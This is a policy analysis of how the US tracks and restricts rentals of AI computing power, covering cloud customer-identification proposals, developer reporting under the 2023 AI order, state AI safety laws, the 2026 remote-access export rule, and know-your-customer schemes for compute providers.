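A developer knows far more about its model than a cloud provider does. It can tell officials what the model is for, how it performed in safety tests and who has copies of the weights. It also knows how much computing power it used in total, even if it rented from several providers. But a developer can leave out embarrassing facts or deliberately not report a training run, and a new company may not report because it doesn't know about the rule.

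A cloud provider has less reason to hide a training run than the customer does, though it may not want to upset a customer that spends billions of dollars. It can measure how much computing the customer uses but not what the model can do, and it can't see work on the customer's own machines or at another provider.

Suppose an Ohio company trains one model with 6 × 10^25 operations at each of two providers. Neither provider sees a run above 10^26 operations, but the company knows the total is 1.2 × 10^26. If the company doesn't report the run, officials won't learn about it. If it had used a single provider, a report from that provider would have revealed the company's failure to report.

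Officials learn most when they can compare the cloud provider's report with the developer's, as tax authorities compare an employer's record of wages with a worker's return. The Biden administration's plans did not provide for this, because only the provider would report on a foreign customer and only the developer would report on an American one.

### The domestic half of the 2023 AI order

Biden put both parts of the plan in section 4.2 of the order. Subsections (c) and (d) concerned foreign cloud customers, as he explained in his message to Congress (*House Document 118-75*). Subsections (a) and (b), which relied on the Defense Production Act, concerned developers and the owners of large clusters.

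Companies that were developing dual-use foundation models, or showed an intent to, would have to tell the government about:

- their training activities, and how they protected them from attack
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to get a model to do something dangerous

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster would have to report its location and computing power. The interim thresholds were again 10^26 operations for a model and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster.

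BIS started with a mandatory survey, which it sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. When Commerce published its proposal for cloud reports on foreign customers three days later, it was already questioning American developers. This is the best evidence that the government did not ignore domestic users of computing power. But the survey could not reveal developers that BIS did not already know about.

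### Quarterly reports

In September 2024, BIS proposed making the reports quarterly. Its draft rule in the Federal Register (2024) would require a "covered U.S. person" to report any training run above 10^26 operations and any new cluster above the threshold, including activities planned for the next six months. BIS would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. After reporting, a company with nothing new would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop.

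Officials would have learned more, and sooner, about American developers' largest training runs than about those of foreign customers. A developer planning a run for September would have had to disclose it by 15 April. A provider would have had to report a foreign customer's run within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. BIS also wanted American developers' test results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events and models that could copy themselves. The report on a foreign customer did not expressly include test results.

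BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and expected the quarterly reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours a year per company if there were 15. Commerce had estimated that a provider's report on a foreign customer would take 20 minutes.

The draft would have revealed much less about who rented large clusters. An owner would have had to report the cluster, but not its customers. BIS could have asked for the customers' names, because the draft did not limit BIS's questions to the listed topics. The draft also leaves it unclear whether a customer who rents an entire cluster "comes into possession" of it.

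A later deal illustrates the problem. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, built the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis. In 2026 it agreed to rent the whole site, equivalent to about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, to its competitor Anthropic, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development. At the training speed used earlier, that many chips could perform 10^26 operations in about ten days. If the draft had been in force, xAI would have reported the cluster when it acquired it, but might not have had to report its new tenant. Officials would have depended on Anthropic to report what it trained there.

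The two proposals' definitions also differ in a way that could have left some companies out of both. A company can qualify as a US person by location under the cloud proposal but not under the September draft, which allows this only for individuals. On the broad reading that Steptoe described, the Shenzhen company with a sales office in San Jose is a US person under the cloud proposal, so its provider would probably not have to report its training run. The company would not have to report on itself under the September draft either, because it is organized under Chinese law.

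### What ended in January 2025

Trump revoked the 2023 AI order through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The revocation also ended the instruction to collect reports from developers and cluster owners. BIS does not appear to have issued a final version of the September draft.

The Defense Production Act still lets the government survey industry, and the older order that delegated this power to Commerce did not depend on Biden's order. BIS could therefore question AI developers again without a new law, but there is no public sign that it has.

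The revocation widened the gap between federal plans for foreign and domestic customers. It left in place Trump's own order on identifying foreign cloud customers but removed the order's domestic counterpart.

### State laws

Three states have since required developers to disclose information. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place duties only on developers. Illinois's SB 315 also covers outside evaluators, but none of the three places duties on compute providers. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have done so, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

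California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The count includes the original training and later modifications, so a model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to pre-train and another 4 × 10^25 to improve through reinforcement learning is above the threshold.

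A frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. It must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish its safety framework and send the office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, usually every three months.

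These duties give California information about risk, but little about who is using computing power. A release report must include the model's languages and intended uses, but not its training compute, data center or cloud provider. A developer doesn't have to publish the report while a training run is in progress. A well-funded startup with little revenue could train a very large model and keep it private without having to send the quarterly summaries.

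Customers who train smaller models, or only run other companies' models, have no reporting duties under SB 53. Google and Amazon may count as developers because of their own models, but that doesn't require them to report on their cloud customers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate in the state. Large frontier developers must also file an ownership disclosure and give the state three contacts. If an owner or ultimate parent is publicly traded, the disclosure must list everyone with at least a 50 percent interest in the developer, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*.

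The New York register resembles a small customer identification program, because it gives a government the names of the owners of companies that use a lot of computing power. But the developers supply the information themselves, and the 50 percent ownership threshold for public companies is twice the one in the 2024 cloud proposal. The register also covers only large developers, most of which are well known.

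Illinois's law also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors can catch false or incomplete statements in a developer's self-reporting, but they can't audit a developer that nobody knows about.

Unlike the federal cloud rules, SB 53 has no nationality test. A foreign company that trains a large enough model may have the same duties as an American one if California has jurisdiction over it.

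### Federal measures since the revocation

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, deals with advanced AI and cybersecurity. The Congressional Research Service describes the order's oversight of new models as voluntary, with no license or approval required before release. Companies that take part can give the government early access to their models. CSIS reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

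Officials can learn more about a model's abilities from early access than from a report on computing power. For example, they might find that a model writes working cyberattacks, which a cloud provider could not learn from its billing records. But they see only the models that companies submit. The published descriptions of the order and the agreements include no requirement that cloud companies identify customers.

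Three proposals in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would go further, though none had become law by early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

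The main duties in all three bills concern AI developers and their models. It is unconfirmed whether any of the bills also requires compute providers to report customers, or covers customers who are not large developers. Evaluators inside a company could learn about its training runs, wherever it rented the chips, but they would not see companies outside the program.

### Who trains the largest models

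Few publicly known models exceed 10^26 operations, and all the likely candidates come from American developers. CSIS found that in May 2026 Epoch AI tracked three: Grok 3, Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. But Epoch AI's mid-2025 list put GPT-4.5 below the threshold and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 above it. The table includes both uncertain cases. Its last column shows how each developer usually obtained computing power, because there is less public information about individual runs.

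| Model | Developer | Estimated training operations | Usual source of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | About 5 × 10^26 | Mostly its own data centers |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | Mostly its own data centers |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26, a speculative estimate | Rented from cloud companies |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 in 2025, later counted above 10^26 | Rented from cloud companies |

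Two of these models almost certainly exceeded the threshold, and their developer mostly used its own machines. The other two are close enough to the threshold that a modest error could change which side either is on. When Epoch AI tested its method of estimating compute from benchmark scores, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

The true number in December 2026 is probably much higher, because developers often don't publish the figures needed for an estimate. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80.

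The amount of hardware in use also suggests an undercount. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. A tenth of that capacity could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 17 days.

Some of the biggest users of computing power are American cloud customers, so a developer that rents its hardware is not necessarily small or anonymous. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Some of the rented hardware is effectively dedicated to one customer. At the end of 2025, Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips and housed much of Anthropic's computing power.

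None of the models identified as above the threshold came from a foreign customer of an American cloud company, but this does not prove that there were none. One model to consider is Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and was released by the Chinese developer Moonshot. The Next Web reports that Moonshot used 20,000 Nvidia chips through the Chinese cloud company Alibaba and had access to newer chips in Southeast Asia. It is unclear where the Alibaba chips were.

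If those 20,000 chips performed like H100s, they would take about 145 days to reach 10^26 operations. Their combined theoretical speed would be about 2 × 10^19 operations per second, a fifth of the interim threshold for a cluster. Even if an American provider had rented them to Moonshot, the deal might not have triggered a report under the 2024 proposal. Foreign use is hard to estimate more broadly. For instance, the totals for China in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* exclude computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

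### How much remained out of view

Developer reports would have covered the largest training runs, but most computing power goes to other work. Epoch AI estimates that the five American developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. The rest served smaller developers, companies running freely available models, recommendation systems and research in fields such as biology. There is no comparable estimate of how much of the rest went to American cloud customers.

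Even a large developer uses most of its chips for something other than final training runs. About half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to running models for users, according to Epoch AI. Most of its research computing in 2024 went to experiments. If that pattern continued in 2025, less than a quarter of the company's computing power that year went to the final runs a threshold is designed to catch.

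*Beyond Training* (2026), a study of rules for AI models in use, found that existing training thresholds impose no duties on those who run models. In its example, a system trained with 10^24 operations could produce many answers or reason for longer, and so match a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 training operations. An American customer could therefore use a large amount of computing power for a dangerous purpose without approaching a reporting threshold.

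Most customers below the thresholds are probably harmless. A startup in Austin that rents 10,000 H100s for 60 days can perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in training. Neither the company nor its provider would have had to report this in 2024, and neither has to under SB 53. A startup in Paris with the same rental would also have fallen below the interim threshold, so Commerce would not have received a report on it either. The difference is that the Paris startup's provider would have verified its identity and kept records that investigators could request.

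Private companies hold much of the information that the government lacks. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The cloud companies among them know who signs their largest contracts, but federal officials get no routine report they could use to decide which American customer to investigate.

The table shows which routine reports would have reached a government under the 2024 proposals and which did in December 2026.

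| Customer and who reports | 2024, as proposed | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign customer, provider reports | Large training runs, normally within 15 days | No training reports; license applications for certain foreign companies under the 2026 remote-access rule |
| Foreign customer, developer reports on itself | No general duty | Safety reports to California if the model is large enough and the state has jurisdiction |
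| American customer, provider reports | None; owners would report large clusters but not who rented them | None |
| American customer, developer reports on itself | Runs above 10^26 operations, every quarter | Safety reports to California; voluntary federal testing |

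## From identifying foreign customers to refusing them

A provider that has identified a foreign customer can still serve it. Under the 2024 proposal, a Chinese company could have proved its identity, rented 200,000 chips in Virginia and trained a very large model, as long as the cloud company reported the run. Export controls let officials refuse a deal before it happens, but until November 2026 these controls applied to sales of advanced chips and generally not to rentals.

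### Why a rental was not an export

In January 2009, BIS advised that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The regulations cover things that cross a border, such as hardware, software and technical information, and a computer in Oregon does not cross a border when someone in Shanghai logs in to it. BIS similarly took the view that a foreigner could remotely run a program on an American server without an export taking place, as long as he could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

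The opinion became much more important after October 2022, when BIS began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip without a license could lawfully rent the same chip in the United States or another country. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access a "path of least resistance" for companies trying to get around the limits on physical chips.

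The Bureau of Industry and Security closed part of this gap in November 2023 by requiring a license to ship advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world. It gave the example of a Chinese cloud provider with a data center in a third country. But a Malaysian-owned data center could still import the chips without a license and rent them to the same Chinese company.

### Chinese companies that rented American chips

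iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company on an American trade blacklist, was an early case. According to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, the company rented access to Nvidia A100 chips through third parties.

American providers had such customers too. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon Web Services account to use A100 and H100 chips. The university went through a Chinese intermediary, so Amazon may not have known who was using the account.

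Later deals were much larger, and several were in Southeast Asia. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that an Indonesian telecommunications company had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for roughly $100 million. The company put them in a Jakarta data center for INF Tech, a Shanghai-based AI company. The arrangement appears to have been lawful, because the buyer was Indonesian and INF Tech only rented the chips.

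The largest reported sums involve Megaspeed, a data center company that buys from Nvidia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between the two companies and says some of the chips may have gone to China. A headline from The Information refers to more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China, which may be a different count of related deals. Both figures are for purchases, so they don't show how much computing power Chinese customers rented.

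Journalists also disagree about Megaspeed's nationality. Johnson calls it Chinese, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) describes it as based in Singapore. If Megaspeed or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, shipping it advanced chips has required a license since 2023. Otherwise, it could generally have bought them for Singapore without a license until November 2026.

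### Special measures

The 2021 order and the 2024 proposal used the term "special measures" for the power to shut out particular foreign persons or countries. The Secretary of Commerce could also allow these customers to have accounts under certain conditions. The name and the idea resemble those of a power over foreign banks that Congress gave the Treasury in the Patriot Act.

The Secretary could act against a person only with reasonable grounds to conclude that the person had a pattern of obtaining American cloud services for cyberattacks, or of supplying them to attackers. Acting against a country required grounds to conclude that a significant number of people there did so. The Secretary would also have to consider the costs to American providers and to legitimate business.

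A special measure could have applied to servers in Virginia, but it was poorly suited to keeping chips from Chinese AI developers. Training a powerful model is not a cyberattack, so Commerce would have needed evidence that a developer, or many people in its country, had misused American cloud services. Commerce also lacked the final rule it needed to impose such a measure.

### The Remote Access Security Act

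Congress could overturn the 2009 opinion by changing the export control statute. The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce control foreigners' remote use of restricted chips much as it controls exports. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the bill would cover some foreign use of computers in the United States and require more customer identification. A provider in Virginia would have to find out which customers were foreign to know whether it needed a license.

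The House has passed the bill, and two Republican and two Democratic senators back the Senate version, S. 3519, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. There is no sign that the Senate has passed it, so the bill does not appear to be law.

In *AI Export Controls*, the American Action Forum expects the bill to make it harder for foreign adversaries to develop AI and military equipment, but also to limit AI development in the United States. It asks lawmakers to weigh the two effects.

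### Conditions on remote access in the chip rules

BIS also tried to control rentals through conditions on chip sales. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 let buyers in 18 favored places receive some shipments without a license. According to a summary on JD Supra, some of these buyers had to promise not to pass on or rent the chips to anyone outside those places. For the largest shipments, BIS had to receive the promise before the chips left. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

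That month it also warned companies that supplying chips to a cloud provider could require a license if the supplier knew that a Chinese customer would use them to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning did not apply to ordinary commercial rentals.

In January 2026, BIS made it easier to sell some chips to China itself. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips. An applicant has to show, among other things, that:

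- the buyer uses know-your-customer procedures to keep military users and other prohibited parties from logging in
- BIS has a list of intended remote users based in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, or with an ultimate parent there
- a buyer that rents out the chips will not transfer models trained on them to undisclosed users without permission

The customer list goes further than the 2024 identity program because it gives officials customers' names before they decide whether to allow the sale. Under the 2024 program, providers would have kept the names until investigators asked for them.

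Oddly, under the January rule a Chinese company could apply for H200s in China and receive case-by-case review, but BIS kept the presumption of denial if the same company wanted them for a data center abroad.

Four months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that the 2023 license requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies abroad still applied. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) added that legitimate data center operators could keep using the chips they already had "until further notice." The guidance did not require a license for renting to Chinese customers.

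### How the 2026 remote-access rule works

The 2026 rule works around the 2009 opinion without fully reversing it. BIS now requires a license to move the chips if a data center will use them to serve certain customers, but it still doesn't treat an ordinary rental as an export.

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the license requirement covers exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfers (changes of user or use within a foreign country). A company needs a license for any of these if it has "knowledge" that the chips are for a data center that will provide a significant volume of computing power to a covered company. The threshold is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" (TPP), a measure of chip capacity.

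The rule covers a customer if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo. The list has more than 20 members, including China (which includes Hong Kong for export controls), Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Sudan. The 2024 proposal treated the Delaware subsidiary of a Shenzhen company as a US person, but this rule covers it.

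"Knowledge" means the same as in the 2024 proposal, so a company cannot protect itself by avoiding the facts. BIS expects chip exporters and data centers to investigate their customers thoroughly, including whether people in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control them. A Chinese shareholder doesn't trigger the license requirement, but might be a sign that the customer's real headquarters is in China.

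Suppose a data center in Norway imports 2,000 H100s for European customers and a year later agrees to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Beijing. The original shipment needs no license under this rule, but the change of use does. The data center's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, is responsible. Morrison Foerster explains that this is true even if that party took no part in the original sale.

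American export controls often exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts. This rule has no such exemption, so installing the chips in a foreign-made server does not avoid the license requirement.

An operator has to add up the capacity of data centers that share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. Otherwise it could split 1,000 chips between two buildings and count each as a small site. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the machines that serve covered companies from those that serve everyone else.

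Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to covered companies before 19 November 2026 have 90 days from that date, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. If they continue without one, they face "future export restrictions." At least one news outlet mistakenly reported that the rule itself would start after 90 days.

BIS reviews applications case by case, so it can still approve a Chinese customer. It doesn't require a license for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online store or social network shows its users. BIS considers these systems less dangerous, but a company can use the same chips to train a language model, so an operator that relies on this exception may have to trust what the customer says it is using the chips for.

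The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, no matter who will use them, because BIS thinks companies there are more likely to divert chips. American-headquartered companies, such as one building a data center in Malaysia, are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments to BIS.

### Data centers inside the United States

The rule does not appear to require a license when a Chinese company rents chips that are already in the United States. The license requirement depends on an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, and the export regulations define an in-country transfer as a change within a foreign country. Renting out chips that stay in the United States involves none of these. BIS also describes the new restrictions as applying to "overseas data centers," although it refers at one point to data centers "wherever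 located," which could suggest otherwise.

This follows from how BIS worked around the 2009 opinion. A chip bound for Norway has to be shipped from the United States or another country, and BIS can attach a condition to that shipment. If the chip stays in Virginia, there is no shipment to regulate, and renting it out is still not an export. The Remote Access Security Act would fill this gap by giving Commerce power over remote access itself.

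The 2024 proposal had nearly the opposite reach, as the table shows. The table assumes that an American provider owns the Virginia data center, that a Norwegian company owns the Norwegian one and uses its own servers, and that every customer is a company without individual beneficial owners.

| Rental | 2024 proposal | 2026 remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing company rents 200,000 H100s in Virginia | Identity check, and a report if it trains a large enough model | No license |
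| Beijing company rents 1,000 H100s in Norway | Not covered | License |
| Beijing company rents 500 H100s in Norway | Not covered | No license, because it is below the threshold |
| Beijing company's Delaware subsidiary rents 1,000 H100s in Norway | Not covered | License |
| London company rents 1,000 H100s in Virginia | Identity check | No license |

Because the 2024 proposal never took effect, a data center in Norway now has more reason than one in Virginia to find out whether a large customer is Chinese. Other laws still prohibit American providers from, for example, serving customers under full sanctions or knowingly supporting foreign military intelligence.

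The government may consider rentals in the United States less risky because American courts can order a provider there to hand over records or cut off a customer. That is a reasonable argument for treating the two locations differently, but it would be stronger if providers had to keep verified records on these customers.

### A threshold of 760 chips

To calculate a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. In 8-bit arithmetic it performs twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long, so the result is the same. This avoids the uncertainty about number formats in the 2023 AI order.

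Dividing 12,000,000 by each chip's TPP gives the number of chips at the threshold:

| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 2,400 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 330 |

The Jakarta data center's 2,300 Blackwell chips would be about seven times the threshold.

At the training speed used earlier, 760 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 useful operations per second, so they would need a little over ten years to reach the 2023 AI order's threshold of 10^26 operations. The order's test for foreign customers also required a cluster with a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations per second, about 130 times that of 760 H100s.

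The two thresholds are far apart partly because they serve different purposes. A reporting threshold picks out the few training runs that officials want to know about. A license threshold determines how much computing power a covered company can use without permission. Officials who want to slow China's AI industry have reason to set the license threshold far below the size of the largest runs, because smaller amounts of computing power are useful too.

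For example, DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. A cluster of 760 H100s could provide that many chip-hours in about five months. V3 was among the best openly available models of its time, though newer models have long since surpassed it. The same cluster could also run a finished model for customers, which a training threshold doesn't cover.

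The thresholds also measure different quantities. The 10^26 figure is an amount of computation, which a provider can estimate in advance but cannot confirm until the customer has finished. TPP measures capacity, which a provider knows when it signs the contract. That makes TPP more practical for a license, because officials must decide before the customer starts.

Companies can still evade a capacity limit that applies to each data center separately. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and have 7,000 chips without anyone needing a license under this provision. Using them together to train one large model would be difficult, but running a finished model across them would be easier, since each site can answer different users. The threshold is therefore more effective against large training runs than against large-scale use of finished models.

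It is also unclear how to count several customers at one site. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s, neither exceeds the threshold, but together they do. Morrison Foerster refers to computing power for "companies" and Wiley to computing power for "an entity," which could lead to different answers. The operator of a small data center with many Chinese customers would need to know which reading is right.

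### The government's case and the objections

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the rule a "logical extension" of existing controls. If a Chinese company needs a license to own a thousand H100s in Malaysia, it makes little sense to let it rent them nearby without one, because it can train the same model either way. BIS fears that such models could help develop weapons, support espionage and cyberattacks, steal algorithms and spread disinformation. Officials said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the aim was to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual for an export control.

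The argument has some merit, but it applies to Virginia as well as Malaysia. The January rule weakens it further, because an administration that may approve H200 sales to data centers in China has to explain why a Chinese company should need a license to rent the same chips in Norway, where the company has less control over them. The administration could answer that both cases now receive individual review and that BIS can refuse either. The Institute for Security and Technology nevertheless finds that the H200 policy creates ambiguity and makes the controls harder to enforce.

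Industry has until January to comment, so the objections published so far are preliminary. Morrison Foerster expects the main disputes to include the threshold and how linked data centers are added up. Operators may have to redesign their networks, investigate the owners of customers they have served for years and renegotiate contracts. They also risk losing customers who do not want to wait for a US government decision.

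The firm also calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies "contestable." Data center operators had reason to rely on the 2009 opinion when they signed those contracts. If BIS now argues that some of the rentals already needed a license, the operators could face penalties for conduct they thought was lawful. BIS would have a stronger case against an operator that ignored signs of military use, which was already restricted, than against one that rented chips to an ordinary Chinese business.

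Enforcement will depend heavily on other countries, because BIS cannot easily inspect a data center in Thailand or question its customers. BIS has warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or tighter limits on the chips they can buy. The warning may persuade governments that want American chips to cooperate, but it could also encourage them to buy Chinese chips where those are good enough.

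## The case for checking every large customer

The 2024 proposal and the 2026 remote-access rule both depend on a customer's nationality. A government could instead make providers identify anyone who rents enough computing power to train a very capable AI model. A laboratory in Ohio would then go through the same checks as one in Lyon, and providers wouldn't have to check someone renting a single server in either place.

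### The scheme of Egan and Heim

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) set out such a scheme, with four main steps, in the same month that Biden signed the 2023 AI order.

The government would first set a threshold for computing use. Egan and Heim suggested the amount used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the figure in Biden's order. Providers would track each customer's total use from its bills.

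The startup in Austin that rents 10,000 H100s for 60 days would just reach this threshold. If its contract covered the whole rental, the provider would check it at the start. If the startup bought time week by week, the provider would get warnings at 50 percent of the threshold, after about 29 days, and at 80 percent, after about 46. At the threshold, the provider would cut off the startup unless it had completed the check. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use far less or far more computing than a leading model needs.

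To identify the customer, the provider would then ask for proof of incorporation, a tax number and the names of directors and senior managers. For key staff and beneficial owners, it would also collect dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identification numbers, and check these details against official registers. Egan and Heim used the Treasury's definition of a beneficial owner, which counts indirect holdings, so a founder in Hangzhou could not avoid the check by holding his shares through another company. The customer would also have to explain in general terms what the computing was for and who else would use it.

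After checking its customers, the provider would report to the government only those that matched an official "high-risk" profile. Warning signs might include a place on the Entity List (the Commerce Department's trade blacklist), an unclear source of money, or a request for far more computing than the leading models need. Ties to a "country of concern" would also count, so nationality would matter in this scheme, but only after the provider had checked the customer.

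Finally, the government could order a provider to pause or end service to a customer that broke the rules. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* recommends the same kind of scheme partly because a provider can cut off rented computing at any time, whereas an exporter cannot take back a chip.

Egan and Heim also wanted substantial fines for cloud providers and suggested rewards for whistleblowers. They based this on the history of banking. American regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985.

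### How it differs from the 2024 proposal

Commerce's proposal, published three months later, would require providers to check first whether a customer was foreign, and only then whether its training run was large enough to report. It therefore covered a design firm in Nairobi with one server but not an Ohio company with 200,000 chips. Egan and Heim's scheme, which starts with size, would cover only the Ohio company.

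The two plans could work together. Egan and Heim suggested light checks for cloud customers in general and thorough checks for those above the threshold. They hoped the 2021 order might provide the legal authority and a new order could fill any gaps. But the 2021 order's legal basis would be hard to extend to American customers, and Heim, Egan and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that domestic oversight would probably need new legislation.

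### Microsoft's call and California's bill

Microsoft had already asked for something similar. According to Egan and Heim, its president, Brad Smith, called in 2023 for techniques inspired by know-your-customer rules to make AI developers more accountable. That September, a committee chaired by a Microsoft executive criticized the planned checks on foreign customers. The two positions are compatible, because Smith was talking about advanced AI and the committee about millions of ordinary accounts. Microsoft also had a commercial interest, since a large provider can afford compliance more easily than a small competitor.

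California came closest to making universal checks law. Its *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to anyone who operated a computing cluster, which it defined with the same figures as the 2023 AI order. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the operators' duties as "know your customer" requirements.

These duties, in section 22604 of the final text, would have begun when a customer used enough computing to train a "covered model." For a new model, this meant more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. The operator would have had to:

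- obtain the customer's identity, contact details, business purpose, and means and source of payment
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- record the internet address and time of each login
- keep records for seven years and give them to the state attorney general on request
- be able to shut down everything the customer was training or running

Much of the list resembles the 2021 order, but it has no nationality test.

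The bill was weaker than Egan and Heim's scheme in several ways. Operators did not have to identify a customer's owners, and had to validate a customer's details only if the customer repeatedly used that much computing. Operators had to be able to shut a customer down, but the section did not specify when they should. The maximum fine for an operator's first violation was $50,000, or 0.05% of the minimum cost of a new covered model.

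SB 1047 failed after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (CalMatters, *SB 1047*, 2024). He objected that a law based on a model's size and cost could miss smaller models with dangerous uses.

| | 2024 proposal | Egan and Heim | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets checked | Foreign customers of any size, and US companies with foreign beneficial owners | Any customer above the compute threshold | Any customer using enough compute to train a covered model |
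| Does the provider identify owners? | Yes | Yes, along with directors and managers | No |
| Does it ask about purpose? | Not in the identity check | Yes | Yes |
| What it reports without a request | Large foreign training runs | Customers that match a high-risk profile | Nothing about customers |
| Power to stop service | For patterns of cyberattacks | For breaking the scheme's rules | Operator must be able to shut down, but no rule on when |

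### Proposals of 2025 and 2026

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) have since gone further than Egan and Heim. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, they made customer checks part of a plan for halting dangerous training runs worldwide. Providers would refuse large amounts of computing to anyone they had not verified, and governments could link the checks to licenses for developers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews a related idea, having providers turn away firms without a training license, and notes that such plans depend on providers cooperating with the authorities.

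Other proposals still covered only foreign customers. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) includes a draft bill that would give Commerce 90 days to finish the 2024 rule, without the training report. The paper cites critics who thought the report would be hard to administer and would not address proven risks. In January 2026, Representative Josh Gottheimer drafted a bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) to find out whether "specified foreign entities" were using American data centers to train AI models.

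*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) combines the two approaches. It suggests auditing how much computing each customer uses, but only for customers above a threshold in countries where misuse is likely.

### When the customer is an AI agent

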